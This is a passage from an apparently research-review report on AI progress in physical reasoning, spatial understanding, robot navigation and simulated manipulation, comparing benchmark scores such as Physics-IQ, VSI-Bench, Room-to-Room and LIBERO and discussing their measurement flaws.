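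The pace was very uneven, though. MAGI-1, a generator from 2025, reached about 55, so most of the gain came within the first year. Part of that early jump must also reflect which models Motamed and colleagues could test. Only two of their generators accepted several seconds of video, and the team could not include some of the strongest competitors of the time.

*Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) introduced WMReward, a technique that connects the two kinds of test. A generator produces several continuations, a model of the V-JEPA type measures how surprising each one is, and the least surprising is kept. The surprise signal can also guide the generator during generation. WMReward raised MAGI-1's score to 62.0. Choosing among several candidates in the same way raised Cosmos 3 Super's score from 59.7 to 63.4. A model that scores near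 chance on IntPhys 2 can evidently still improve a generator's physics, presumably because the generator's mistakes are often cruder than the ones in the benchmark.

### An audit and a new scale

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) gave reason to doubt what the scores measured. It checked the 198 films used for scoring and found unclear descriptions in 69. Some descriptions were wrong. Others did not say whether an action had already happened or was still to come, or left out something that the outcome depends on, such as the speed of a ball. In 59 films, something unrelated to the experiment moved, and a generator lost points for failing to reproduce that movement.

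The corrected benchmark uses clearer descriptions, adapted to each generator, and ignores the stray movements. It also scores each film separately by averaging four ratios, each capped at 1, between the generator's result and that of a second real take. Better descriptions raised the scores of five of the six generators tested, and ignoring the stray movements lowered all six. The ranking changed considerably, with Wan 2.2 falling from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because the new descriptions stopped much of its unwanted camera movement, so at least some of what looked like bad physics came from misunderstood camera instructions.

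Scores on the new scale cannot be compared with the old ones, so progress since June 2026 has to be measured separately. Grok Imagine Video, which led the comparison by Rädsch and colleagues, scores 34.8 with one frame as input. By October, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) listed Cosmos 3 Super at 42.7, a gain of 7.9 points, or 1.4-fold in odds. But in the same table, a smaller model, Cosmos 3 Nano, rose from 30.2 to 37.3 when only the generation settings and the level of detail in the prompt changed, so setup alone can produce a difference of seven or eight points. Cosmos 3 also came out in the same month as the corrected benchmark, so the rise reflects a wider choice of models at least as much as progress over time.

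Results for MiniMax H3, a Chinese generator with publicly available weights, support the same conclusion. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* gives it 39.8 from one frame and 37.7 from three seconds of video. *Get the Next Moment Right* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 36.4 and 42.9, measured in November. The two sets of results differ on whether seeing more of the video helps.

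Another problem is that the films are public, so a model may have seen them in training. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* trained a small generator on the center camera's view of the benchmark's own experiments, which covered 66 scenes, and tested it on the left and right views. It scored 41.3, compared with 30.7 on all three views for the generator without this training, so familiarity with the scenes added about ten points. Few companies disclose their training films, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from having seen the benchmark's films.

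The paper's main method, which is more interesting as evidence about physics, gives the generator a forecast from a V-JEPA-type model and trains it, on videos that exclude Physics-IQ, to keep that forecast in line with what happens next. With one frame as input, the method raised Cosmos 3 Nano's score from 37.3 to 43.6, above that of Cosmos 3 Super, which is four times larger. The best result in the table, 52.1 with three seconds of video as input, combines the method with selection among ten candidates.

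### What the generators get wrong

Liu and colleagues manually reviewed 100 videos from each of two video generators. Most failures were wrong or missing events. For instance, a ball that should have rolled down a glass panel went back onto the table. Errors in speed or position often resulted from a wrong event.

They then used GPT-6 Astra to plan each film a short stretch at a time. The language model predicts the next event, the generator produces a short clip of it, and software checks whether the event took place. If it did not, the generator produces another clip. With three seconds of film as input, this method raised MiniMax H3's score from 42.9 to 47.4. The gain suggests that a language model can sometimes predict what should happen when the video generator cannot show it, though the checking and repeated attempts surely account for some of the improvement. Much of the remaining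 gap to 100 probably comes from details of timing and shape that a verbal plan does not fix.

A model with a low Physics-IQ score can also produce videos that mostly look plausible. Cosmos 3 Nano gets 4.5 out of 5 on WorldModelBench, which includes a rating of whether a video respects physics, but 30 out of 100 on Physics-IQ Verified without the detailed prompt. A generated ball may roll in a physically possible way and still end up somewhere other than where the real ball did. This hardly matters for entertainment, but a robot that relies on the prediction to catch the ball will miss it.

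### The BAAI ranking of November 2026

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) published a broader ranking on 24 November 2026, covered in 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026). BAAI tested 16 video generators as world models, meaning simulators of how a scene will develop, on 1,113 items covering 14 abilities. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, came first with 53.32 points. The best open-weight model, MiniMax H3, came eighth. Closed models averaged 48.7 points and open ones 30.3.

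Researchers mostly report Physics-IQ scores for open models, because they can retrain and modify them. Kling 4.0 does not appear in either of the two late-2026 comparisons on Physics-IQ Verified. The best generators may well score higher than the published results.

BAAI reported that the models struggled with physical laws, cause and effect, understanding and extrapolating spatial layouts, and working out poses and forces under constraints. It also found that they generalized poorly to complex scenes and that their safety needed work. These were the first results under its new system, so there is no earlier score to compare them with. A score of 53.32 is also hard to interpret because the coverage gives neither a human baseline nor a chance level.

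BAAI separately ranked 30 models on questions about the physical world, and Gemini 4 Argon led with 75 points overall. The models averaged 83.8 for scientific understanding but 37.8 for short-term memory, so a model that knows a lot of physics may still lose track of an object. The low memory score fits the explanation that Bordes and colleagues gave for IntPhys 2, where a model has to remember an object while it is out of sight.

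## Spatial reasoning from images and video: VSI-Bench and later tests

VSI-Bench shows a model a video filmed while walking through an interior, then asks a question about the place. Most of the space is out of view at any moment, so a model that loses track of a ball behind a screen will probably have trouble here too. The best scores rose from 45.4 in December 2024 to about 73 in autumn 2026, compared with 79 for people. Much of the rise came from small models trained on questions very similar to those in the test, and part of it disappears on corrected versions of the test.

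### The questions and one worked item

Yang and colleagues took their videos from three collections of interiors that other researchers had scanned in 3D. The scans record each object's position and size, so a program could fill in question templates and compute the answers for seven of the eight question types. People wrote the questions for the eighth type, route planning.

Four question types require a numerical answer: the number of objects of one kind, the length of an object's longest side, the distance between two objects, or the size of the room. Numerical answers earn partial credit for each of the ten error tolerances they meet. The other four types are multiple choice. The model must identify which of four objects is nearest to a given one, the direction of an object from someone standing at one place and facing another, the turns a robot must take along a route, or the order in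 which objects first appear in the video.

In one item, a robot's route leads from the door to the bed and then towards the window, and the model has to supply the turn at the bed. In the video, the camera pans right from the bed to the window. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "right", but the correct answer is "left". Suppose the door is on the south side of the room and the window is on the west side. A person who films the bed from the north, facing south, turns right to show the window, which matches Gemini's answer. The robot arrives from the door facing north, so it has to turn left. To answer correctly, the model has to work out a layout of the room that does not depend on the camera, and then how that layout looks from the robot's position.

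Yang and colleagues had Gemini explain 163 of its wrong answers and traced about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning rather than misrecognized objects or misread questions. The model wrote these explanations after answering, so they may not reflect how it reached its answers.

In a second, more direct experiment, Gemini had to place the objects from a video on a ten-by-ten grid. The distance between two objects was correct to within one square for 64% of the closest pairs and for none of the most distant ones. When Gemini drew such a map before answering, its accuracy on nearest-object questions rose from 46% to 56%. Given a correct map, it reached 66%, and with a correct map on a finer grid, 78%. Building the layout is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but even with a correct map Gemini stayed well below the human score of 95%.

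### Scores since December 2024

*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on VSI-Bench and seven other benchmarks. The table compares the paper's VSI-Bench results with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, as reprinted in *SpatialSpeak* (2026). Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model when VSI-Bench appeared.

| Question type | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | GPT-5, 2025 | Gain in points |
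|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 94.3 | 56.2 | 53.3 | −2.9 |
| Distance between objects | 47.0 | 30.9 | 34.5 | 3.6 |
| Object size | 60.4 | 64.1 | 73.3 | 9.2 |
| Room size | 45.9 | 43.6 | 47.5 | 3.9 |
| Nearest object | 94.7 | 51.3 | 63.7 | 12.4 |
| Relative direction | 95.8 | 46.3 | 48.7 | 2.4 |
| Route planning | 95.8 | 36.0 | 50.3 | 14.3 |
| Order of appearance | 100.0 | 34.6 | 68.9 | 34.3 |
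| Average | 79.2 | 45.4 | 55.0 | 9.6 |

People could rewatch the videos as often as they liked. They were almost perfect on layout and mediocre at estimating measurements.

The gain between the two models is just as uneven. Order of appearance accounts for 44% of it, and those questions mostly test memory for when something appeared rather than where it was. Without them, the average would have risen by about six points instead of almost ten. Scores on relative direction, which depends most on taking another viewpoint, hardly changed.

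After GPT-5, small models trained specifically for spatial questions took the record. SenseNova-SI, described in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, reached 68.8. *SpatialSpeak* reported 73.0 for a four-billion-parameter model in September 2026, and *SpatialMind* reported 72.3 for a larger one that November.

If the score is treated as a success rate, the rise from 45.4 to 73.0 multiplied the odds of success by about 3.3 in 21 months, or roughly twofold per year. That is slower than the pace on software tasks, which is 2.8-fold per year on METR's long-run trend and about sevenfold at the pace of late 2026. The estimate is also generous for general models, because the record holders had been trained on this kind of question.

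Small changes in test procedure can affect scores as much as a new generation of models. In Cai and colleagues' tests, an open 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 57.9, ahead of GPT-5, under the benchmark's own instructions to answer directly. When told to reason first and put its answer in a fixed format, the same model scored 39.7, while GPT-5 lost only about two points. Yang and colleagues had found in 2024 that step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average on VSI-Bench.

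### GPT-5 on eight benchmarks

Cai and colleagues sorted the tasks in their eight benchmarks into six abilities. They corrected each score for chance, so that guessing gives 0% and a perfect result 100%, to make multiple-choice tests with different numbers of options comparable. On this scale, GPT-5 averaged 43% and people 86%.

GPT-5 did better on some of the abilities in this average than on others. It was at or near human level in measurement and in simple relations between objects in a single view. On the SITE benchmark, it scored 74% on spatial relations, compared with 73% for people. Cai and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because people did worse on SITE than on the other benchmarks, which makes their level easier to match.

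Perspective-taking, or working out how a scene looks from another position, was far weaker. On MindCube, a benchmark devoted to it, GPT-5 had a corrected score of 35%, compared with 92% for people. On the relative-direction questions in VSI-Bench, the corresponding scores were 14% and 94%.

Mental reconstruction means inferring an object's complete shape from a few views. GPT-5 did worse than guessing on questions about rotating objects in three dimensions. The best model's score on these questions was about 46 points below the equivalent score for flat shapes, so the difficulty comes more from the third dimension than from rotation itself.

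GPT-5 also failed to fold a flat pattern into a cube. Across five folding and assembly tasks, the best models trailed people by 30 to more than 50 points. When asked to count the blocks in a stack, GPT-5 counted the visible ones correctly but did not infer the ones hidden behind them.

The same team's later work suggests that training can reduce some of these weaknesses. SenseNova-SI, trained on much more spatial data, scored 85.7% on MindCube, compared with 56.3% for GPT-5 and 94.6% for people before correction for chance. But on MMSI-Bench, whose questions require combining several images, it scored only 43.3%, compared with 41.8% for GPT-5 and 97.2% for people. This suggests that the training did not produce a general ability to change viewpoint, which should have raised the MMSI-Bench score more because eight of the benchmark's task types involve perspective-taking.

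Epoch AI's page for *SpatialViz-Bench*, which tests three-dimensional rotation, folding and assembly, still lists models far below the human score of about 82%. Its figures come from the benchmark's paper, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

### Rotation, perspective and the models of late 2026

SpinBench, published in 2026, focuses on rotation and perspective. People get 91.2% of its questions right. SpinBench tested 43 multimodal models and found a strong bias towards the camera's viewpoint, as in Gemini's answer about the bed and the window. The models also understood rotation poorly and gave inconsistent answers when the same relation was reworded, for instance from "the cup is left of the plate" to "the plate is right of the cup".

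The questions that took people longer were also harder for the models. METR had found almost no such link for questions about videos. The time people take may therefore be a workable measure of difficulty for spatial tasks where the effort goes into a mental operation, such as rotating an object further, rather than into searching through a video.

*Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) allows a comparison that includes GPT-6 Astra. It contains 500 questions about 20 recorded scenes, in six groups.

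| Question group | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (change of position) | 41.7% | 42.9% | 54.8% | 50.0% |
| Rotation | 27.7% | 56.6% | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Distance | 17.9% | 17.9% | 33.3% | 27.4% |
| Depth | 69.9% | 92.8% | 97.6% | 91.6% |
| Height | 88.0% | 95.2% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Relative position | 77.1% | 90.4% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| All questions | 53.6% | 65.8% | 74.2% | 71.8% |

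In the 13 months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the odds of a correct answer grew by a factor of only 1.3, although they doubled for rotation, which improved the most. This comparison is probably the cleanest measure of the recent pace for general models, because the company and the questions are the same. However, three of the six question groups leave little room for improvement, and each overall score is based on 500 questions, which gives it a margin of error of about four points.

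Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra, though the difference is too small to be meaningful. If spatial reasoning had improved as fast as mathematics, GPT-6 Astra should have clearly outscored a model more than a year older. The low distance scores are surprising because GPT-5 did well at measurement in 2025. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model all scored exactly 17.86% on distance, which may be a coincidence or may mean that something about the questions leads models to make the same mistakes.

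Models do better on other kinds of questions. In Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 answered 93.8% of 80 questions correctly, and nine of 16 models got a perfect score on questions about how objects relate and connect. Tests that use a fixed set of images also don't measure newer models' ability to choose their own views. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that GPT-6 Astra, while controlling a robot, deliberately moved the camera to get the views it needed. A model that can look from another angle may need less mental rotation.

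### Guessing the length of a bed

A bed is about two metres long in almost any home, so a model can estimate its length well without video. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the beds in VSI-Bench average 216 cm, with a standard deviation of 17 cm. If a model always answers 216 cm, its error on a 200 cm bed is 8%, which meets nine of the ten tolerances and earns 0.9 points.

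Counting questions have a similar weakness. The correct answer is "two" for more than half of them, and answering "two" when the true number is three still earns 0.4 points.

To test how far such habits can go, Brown and colleagues trained a simple statistical model that received no video and relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. It scored 61.4 on object size, while people who had watched the videos scored 60.4. The statistical model had an unfair advantage because it learned the averages from other answers in the benchmark, but a language model can learn typical furniture sizes from text. GPT-5's score of 73.3 on object size is therefore weak evidence that it measures anything in the video. Cai and colleagues noticed that in its written reasoning, GPT-5 usually identifies the objects, recalls their typical sizes and derives an estimate.

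It is reasonable to judge scale from the typical sizes of objects. People do it too, and a drinks can of known height is a good ruler for the things around it. But this method can mislead when an object is not its typical size. *From Indoor to Open World* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a case with a miniature room at one-third scale. A model estimated the miniature bed's length at 1.9 metres, which is right for an ordinary bed but about three times too long for this one. The example shows that the model assumes typical sizes by default. It does not prove that the model cannot measure, because a small room filmed from close up can look much like a large one filmed from further away.

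Wu and colleagues also removed the images and found that GPT-4o's distance estimates on VSI-Bench barely got worse. But Yang and colleagues had measured a score of only 5.3 for GPT-4o on those questions, so the score may have had little room to fall.

Their outdoor benchmark, OpenBench, is stronger evidence. It has 8,736 questions about videos filmed at walking pace in parks, campuses and squares, where knowledge of furniture helps little. On a sample of 270 questions, people scored 60.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8. The model came fairly close to people in estimating distances, scoring 33.8 against their 39.2, but on relative direction it got 23.1%, about chance, while people got 83.3%.

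Gains on VSI-Bench mostly did not carry over to OpenBench. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter model from the next Qwen generation scored 22 points higher on VSI-Bench than the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On OpenBench, it scored less than five points higher.

### Whether the gains survive correction

Brown and colleagues advise benchmark designers to "train on the test set". They split the VSI-Bench questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. The model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. Because it saw no video, the improvement can only come from regularities in the questions and answers.

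Brown and colleagues then wrote filters that removed the 2,768 questions, out of 5,130, that were easiest to guess, and tested models on both versions with and without video. The models included LLaVA-Video-7B, a general video model that they also trained on 10,000 new questions made with the VSI-Bench templates, and Cambrian-S, a spatial reasoning model that they had built with other researchers.

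| Model | Original, with video | Original, no video | Pruned, with video | Pruned, no video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B after training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 46.9 | 58.3 | 32.3 |

On the original test, training raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it, so the model could make nearly all of the apparent progress in spatial reasoning without seeing the room. On the pruned test, the gains were 17.4 and 11.7 points. Most of the gain with video remained, but guessing could still account for up to two thirds of it. The share due to guessing may be lower, because a model with video may work out answers that it could also have guessed.

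On the pruned test, Cambrian-S scored about eight points lower with video and almost 15 lower without it, so the gain from video grew from 19 to 26 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gain at about 19, which confirms that the filters removed guessable questions in particular. However, the filters also changed the mix of questions, keeping almost all of the easy direction questions but only one in seven of the medium ones, so a drop in score between the two versions does not measure guessing alone.

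*ReVSI* (2026) rebuilds the test instead of just removing questions. The original answers came from 3D scans, which sometimes missed objects plainly visible in the video or got their size wrong. Many models also receive only 16 to 64 frames of each video, and some of the objects in the questions appear in none of those frames. *ReVSI* corrects the object data by hand for 381 scenes and provides separate sets of questions for different numbers of frames. It also drops beds and toilets from the size questions, balances the answers to the counting questions and leaves out questions about order of appearance.

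All the proprietary models the team tested kept or improved their scores. Open models lost up to 40%, and models trained specifically for spatial questions gained much less from that training than they had on VSI-Bench. Some models still estimated object sizes surprisingly well when every frame was black. These results suggest that VSI-Bench had, if anything, understated the ability of the leading general models, and there is no sign that guessing explains their modest progress. The specialized models' rise into the seventies is less trustworthy.

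*Annotations as Rollouts* (2026) reports results for one such model, Video-ORA, which led VSI-Bench in its developers' comparison. Video-ORA scored 14.9 points lower on ReVSI than on VSI-Bench, while its base model scored 6.3 points lower. Its lead over the base model therefore shrank by 8.6 points but did not disappear. ReVSI also adds direction questions in which the observer faces away from an object instead of towards it. Video-ORA's training data contained only the "towards" version. It improved on that version but got worse on the "away" version, and its overall score for relative direction hardly changed.

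## Navigation and map-building

Progress in navigation has varied widely by task. In 2019 a simulated robot could already travel to a given coordinate almost without fail. In 2026, strong systems for finding a named object still failed in a fifth to a half of attempts, depending on the buildings they were tested in. Language models following written directions succeeded at most 16% of the time with two methods from 2024, and 81% of the time in September 2026.

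### Travel to a given coordinate

In PointGoal navigation, a simulated robot starts at a random place in a home it has never entered and must reach a point, for example one 8 metres north and 3 metres east. It has no map, only a camera and a sensor that always gives its exact position and heading relative to the start. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the point.

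*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) came close to solving this test with reinforcement learning. The program received a reward for each reduction in its walking distance to the goal, a small penalty for each step and a bonus for arriving by a short route. The simulator had the full floor plan, so it could calculate the reward at every step without human labelling.

DD-PPO is a way to run this training on many processors at once. Each of 64 graphics processors ran four simulated robots, collected up to 128 steps from each and calculated how the program should change. The processors then averaged their changes and all applied the same update. Large buildings take longer to simulate, so the slowest processors stopped collecting early once most of the others had finished. In under three days, the robots took 2.5 billion steps, or about 80 years of practice at one step per second.

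The two best versions of the program by Wijmans and colleagues reached the goal in 99.7% and 99.9% of attempts in unfamiliar buildings, and in 98% to 99% on a separate test set. The amount of training was decisive. In earlier studies, learned programs performed worse than conventional mapping and planning software after 5 million training steps, but better after 75 million. Wijmans and colleagues found that their program was still improving after a billion steps. A physical robot could not have trained for that long, and it would have damaged itself and its surroundings.

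The success rate does not show whether a robot wandered around before it arrived. Researchers therefore also report success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = average of S × l / max(l, p)

Success weighted by path length (SPL) scores a failed attempt as 0 and a successful one as the length of the shortest route divided by the distance the robot actually travelled, then averages the scores. Suppose the shortest route is 10 metres in each of four attempts. The robot reaches the goal after 10 metres in the first, 12.5 in the second and 20 in the third, and never arrives in the fourth. The attempts score 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so the success rate is 75% but the SPL is only 0.575.

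The best DD-PPO version had an SPL of 0.969, so it took almost the shortest possible route through homes it had never seen. Variety in the training homes helped. Adding poorly scanned buildings to the training set raised one version's SPL from 0.922 to 0.956, even though the test buildings were well scanned.

### Finding a named object

In object-goal navigation, the robot gets only a word, such as "chair", and must find an object of that kind. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) describes the two usual sets of scanned buildings, HM3D and MP3D. HM3D has six kinds of object, including beds and toilets. MP3D has larger buildings and 21 kinds of object, some of them small or easily confused, such as cushions and towels. The robot must stop within a metre of the object, at a spot from which the object is visible.

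In July, *SkillNav* (2026) reported a success rate of 75.9% and an SPL of 0.43 on the newer version of HM3D, and a success rate of 48.3% on MP3D. *Memory Over Maps* (2026) had reported a higher success rate on MP3D in March, 54.5%, with an SPL of 0.32. The highest recent success rate on HM3D, 78.5%, comes from *GLAM* (2026), which reran an existing method, BSC-Nav, on half of the benchmark.

The rate of progress is hard to estimate from these numbers because they come from different versions of the test. SkillNav scored 69.7% on the older version of HM3D, about six points lower than on the newer one, even after its developers had removed faulty items.

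The low SPL is partly unavoidable, because the metric compares the agent's path with the shortest route, which is the one someone who already knew where the object was would take. A person looking for the television in an unfamiliar house would also check some wrong rooms. SkillNav's figures on the newer HM3D imply that a typical successful search covered a bit less than twice the shortest distance.

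### Following written directions

Room-to-Room gives the robot more help because its directions describe the route. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* built the test from 360-degree photographs of 90 buildings, taken about two metres apart. More than 400 people spent a total of about 1,600 hours writing the directions. Routes average 10 metres, and an attempt succeeds if the robot chooses to stop less than 3 metres from the goal.

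In 2017 the first trained model succeeded 20.4% of the time, compared with 86.4% for people and 13.2% for a robot moving at random. The model succeeded 38.6% of the time in buildings it had trained in and 21.8% in new ones, so much of what it had learned applied only to those buildings.

The original test was also easier than it looked, because the robot jumped from one photograph to the next and could not bump into anything or lose its position. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) removed these aids and made the robot move in small steps and turns. Success rates were much lower, and the paper concluded that the earlier scores might have been inflated.

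The table gives results on this continuous version. The 2024 rows come from *Three-Step Nav* (2026) and the others from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which reprints the September result from *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026).

| System | Date | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT-CE (language model) | 2024 method | 7% | 0.05 |
| NavGPT-CE (language model) | 2024 method | 16% | 0.10 |
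| Robostral Navigate (trained for navigation) | listed October 2026 | 77.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no navigation training by the testers | September 2026 | 81.3% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra with notes from training buildings | October 2026 | 80% | 0.68 |
| The same, with ten times the step budget | October 2026 | 88% | 0.77 |

The odds of success grew about 23-fold in the roughly two years from NavGPT-CE to GPT-6 Astra in September, or nearly fivefold a year. That rate is between METR's long-run trend for software tasks and the sevenfold pace of late 2026. The estimate is rough because the software around the language model also changed, but progress in this domain is clearly not slow.

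GPT-6 Astra has probably come close to human level, but the evidence is not conclusive. The human score comes from the original version, where people clicked from one photograph to the next. The GPT-6 Astra results cover only 100 routes, so the 88% score has a margin of error of about six points. The testers also gave the larger step budget only to attempts that had failed and kept the better result, so the score could not fall. The notes from training buildings made no visible difference, though the two studies used different reasoning settings.

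Some of the remaining failures have little to do with understanding the directions. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) tested the model on 50 of the same routes and found that it could match landmarks to the directions yet fail to make progress or stop in the right place. In the October test with the standard step budget, GPT-6 Astra entered the goal area on 84 routes but ended there on only 80.

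### Drawing a floor plan from photographs

Following directions does not require a map of the whole home. *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026 by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, measures map-building separately. A model has to draw floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photographs, and can keep notes from one apartment to the next.

Software reads the rooms and doors from the drawing and compares them with the real plan. Half of the score is the number of room connections found in both plans divided by the number found in either, an overlap measure like the one in Physics-IQ. The other half covers the number of doors per room, how densely the rooms connect, the total numbers of rooms and doors, and the orientation of the doors. The final scale runs from 0 for a random baseline to 1 for a perfect plan. According to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, no AI judge takes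 part in the scoring.

*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund et al., 2025) reported that, on the first version of the test, most models' floor plans scored no better than plans drawn without any photographs. When the second version came out, GPT-5.5 led with 0.362. By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, matching the human score. If the score is treated like a success rate, the odds of success grew about 2.5-fold in less than six months, which is close to the recent pace in software.

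The human score is a weak reference point, however. Petersson and colleagues had a person draw plans of only 12 apartments, using the same photographs in a computer folder and following the same rules. The human baseline in the second version also covers 12 apartments, so it probably reuses those drawings. Every human plan connected the rooms correctly, but the person lost points for ranking the rooms by size incorrectly.

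Such a mistake could lower the score a lot, because the first version identified rooms only by their size rank. For example, an apartment's hall might be the fourth-largest room, with doors to the living room, the bedroom, the kitchen and the bathroom, which is the smallest. Someone who gets every door right but draws the bathroom slightly larger than the hall swaps ranks four and five. The software then finds only one of seven connections in common, an overlap of 0.14 instead of 1.

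If the second version still identifies rooms this way, the human score of 0.586 greatly understates how well the person understood the apartments. Models mostly get the number of rooms about right, and weaker ones lose points for mistakes about which rooms connect. Gemini 4 Carbon may therefore have matched the human score while making more serious mistakes about the layout. The models' improvement is more convincing than the tie because it does not depend on the human baseline.

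### A physical robot that fetches butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) used a real robot to test language models from the same period as the first Blueprint-Bench. The robot is a low wheeled base with a camera and a laser scanner but no arm. The model can drive, turn, take photographs, look at a map and send the robot to a coordinate, while ordinary software finds the path and avoids obstacles. The benchmark divides the job of delivering butter to someone in a home or office into five partial tasks and one complete run.

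Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 40% of its attempts. Three people who steered the robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand, averaged 95%. Navigation accounts for only part of this gap. Every model failed the task that requires the robot to notice that the user has left the place marked on the map and ask where they are. Another task requires the robot to wait until the user has taken the butter.

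Three of the six models always drove to the entrance and found the packages there. In the route-planning task, the robot could travel at most 4 metres per command, so the model had to divide a longer route into stages. People always succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of five attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro in two and GPT-5 in none. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude's three successes to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the goal, through the walls, and after enough failed moves the robot sometimes drifted around the corner by accident.

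Physical navigation remains unreliable with newer models. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in nine of 23 navigation and search attempts (39%) with a wheeled robot in 2026. These tasks differ from those in Butter-Bench, so the two results do not form a trend. The model's success rate with the robot was far below its rate in simulated buildings.

### What separates the quick cases from the slow ones

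Navigation is much harder without a position sensor. Wijmans and colleagues also trained their program with an ordinary colour camera instead of a depth camera, and it still reached the goal 99.1% of the time. When they removed the position sensor as well, the SPL was only 0.15 after 2.5 billion steps. Training on a huge scale had made the program excellent at getting around obstacles, but it mostly could not keep track of its position from images alone.

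Longer tasks give a robot more chances to fail. Every model in Artificial Analysis' humanoid test could reach a single goal, but GPT-6 Astra completed only 28.9% of LHPR-VLN's routes, which each have two to four goals in sequence. A robot that reaches each goal 80% of the time will reach three in a row about half the time, even if it forgets nothing in between.

Navigation is harder when a robot has to search, because it also needs memory. SkillNav records where the robot has been and what it has tried so that it does not search the same places again. Its SPL on MP3D was 0.06 higher than that of MerNav, an earlier method, but its success rate was 2.5 points lower. The memory seems to have shortened the searches without making them succeed more often.

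The usual object-goal tests also erase the robot's memory after every search, although a household robot would keep learning about the same home. *VTM-Nav* (2026) lets a robot keep what it has learned about a building from one search to the next. *Beyond Episodic Recall* (2026) uses a test with 927 sequences of three goals, 288 of which require changing floors. A method that remembers the first search should do better in the later ones, which a test of single searches cannot measure.

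Language instructions made navigation harder in 2017, but by 2026 they probably made it easier. Room-to-Room, which gives the robot a paragraph of directions, and MP3D, which gives it a one-word object to find, use the same collection of scanned buildings, and success rates are now higher on Room-to-Room. Part of the difference comes from Room-to-Room's more generous 3-metre limit and from newer models. But directions also spare the robot most of the search, because someone who knows the building has already worked out the route.

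## Manipulation in simulation: LIBERO and BEHAVIOR

LIBERO and BEHAVIOR are simulated benchmarks in which robots handle household objects. Both supply human demonstrations of the tasks they test. Most of LIBERO's tasks are short, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and by 2026 the best policies succeeded in almost 99% of attempts. BEHAVIOR's tasks are whole chores that take a person several minutes. The winner of its 2025 challenge fully completed 12.4% of attempts, and the 2026 winner fully completed 48.2%.

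### LIBERO's tasks and scores

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 130 tasks for a robot arm, sorted into four suites. In every task of the Spatial suite, the arm has to put a particular bowl on a plate, and only its location distinguishes it from a second, identical bowl. The Object suite has the arm move a different object in each task. In the Goal suite, the objects and their positions stay the same and only the goal changes. These three suites have ten tasks each. The fourth has 100, ten of which are longer and form a set known as LIBERO-Long. Papers on robot policies usually report results for the 40 tasks in Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

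Experts recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by teleoperation. Each task's goal is a list of logical statements, such as On(bowl, plate) or Open(drawer). An attempt succeeds only when all of them are true, with no partial credit for meeting some.

Liu and colleagues wanted to study whether a robot can learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. Their first results therefore average the success rate on each new task over eleven points during training, including the start, and are not ordinary success rates. With a method that replays examples of earlier tasks, the best network design averaged 65% on Spatial, 70% on Object and 48% on Long. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported that by October 2025 most VLAs succeeded more than 95% of the time. A year later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 98.2% for its own policy and gave 98.6% as the best published result.

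Measured from 61%, the average of the three 2023 figures, the odds of success grew about 45-fold in a little over three years, or roughly threefold a year. This overstates the growth because the early figures include the beginning of training, when a policy can hardly do anything. Scores also have little room left to rise. With 50 attempts at each of 40 tasks, the gap between 98.2% and 98.6% is eight attempts in 2,000, which could easily be luck.

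### What happens when the bottle moves

Zhou and colleagues noticed that LIBERO's test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks. The instruction, objects and background are the same, and the objects' starting positions differ so little that a person can barely see the difference. A policy could therefore do well by repeating a movement from the demonstrations while using little information about the scene.

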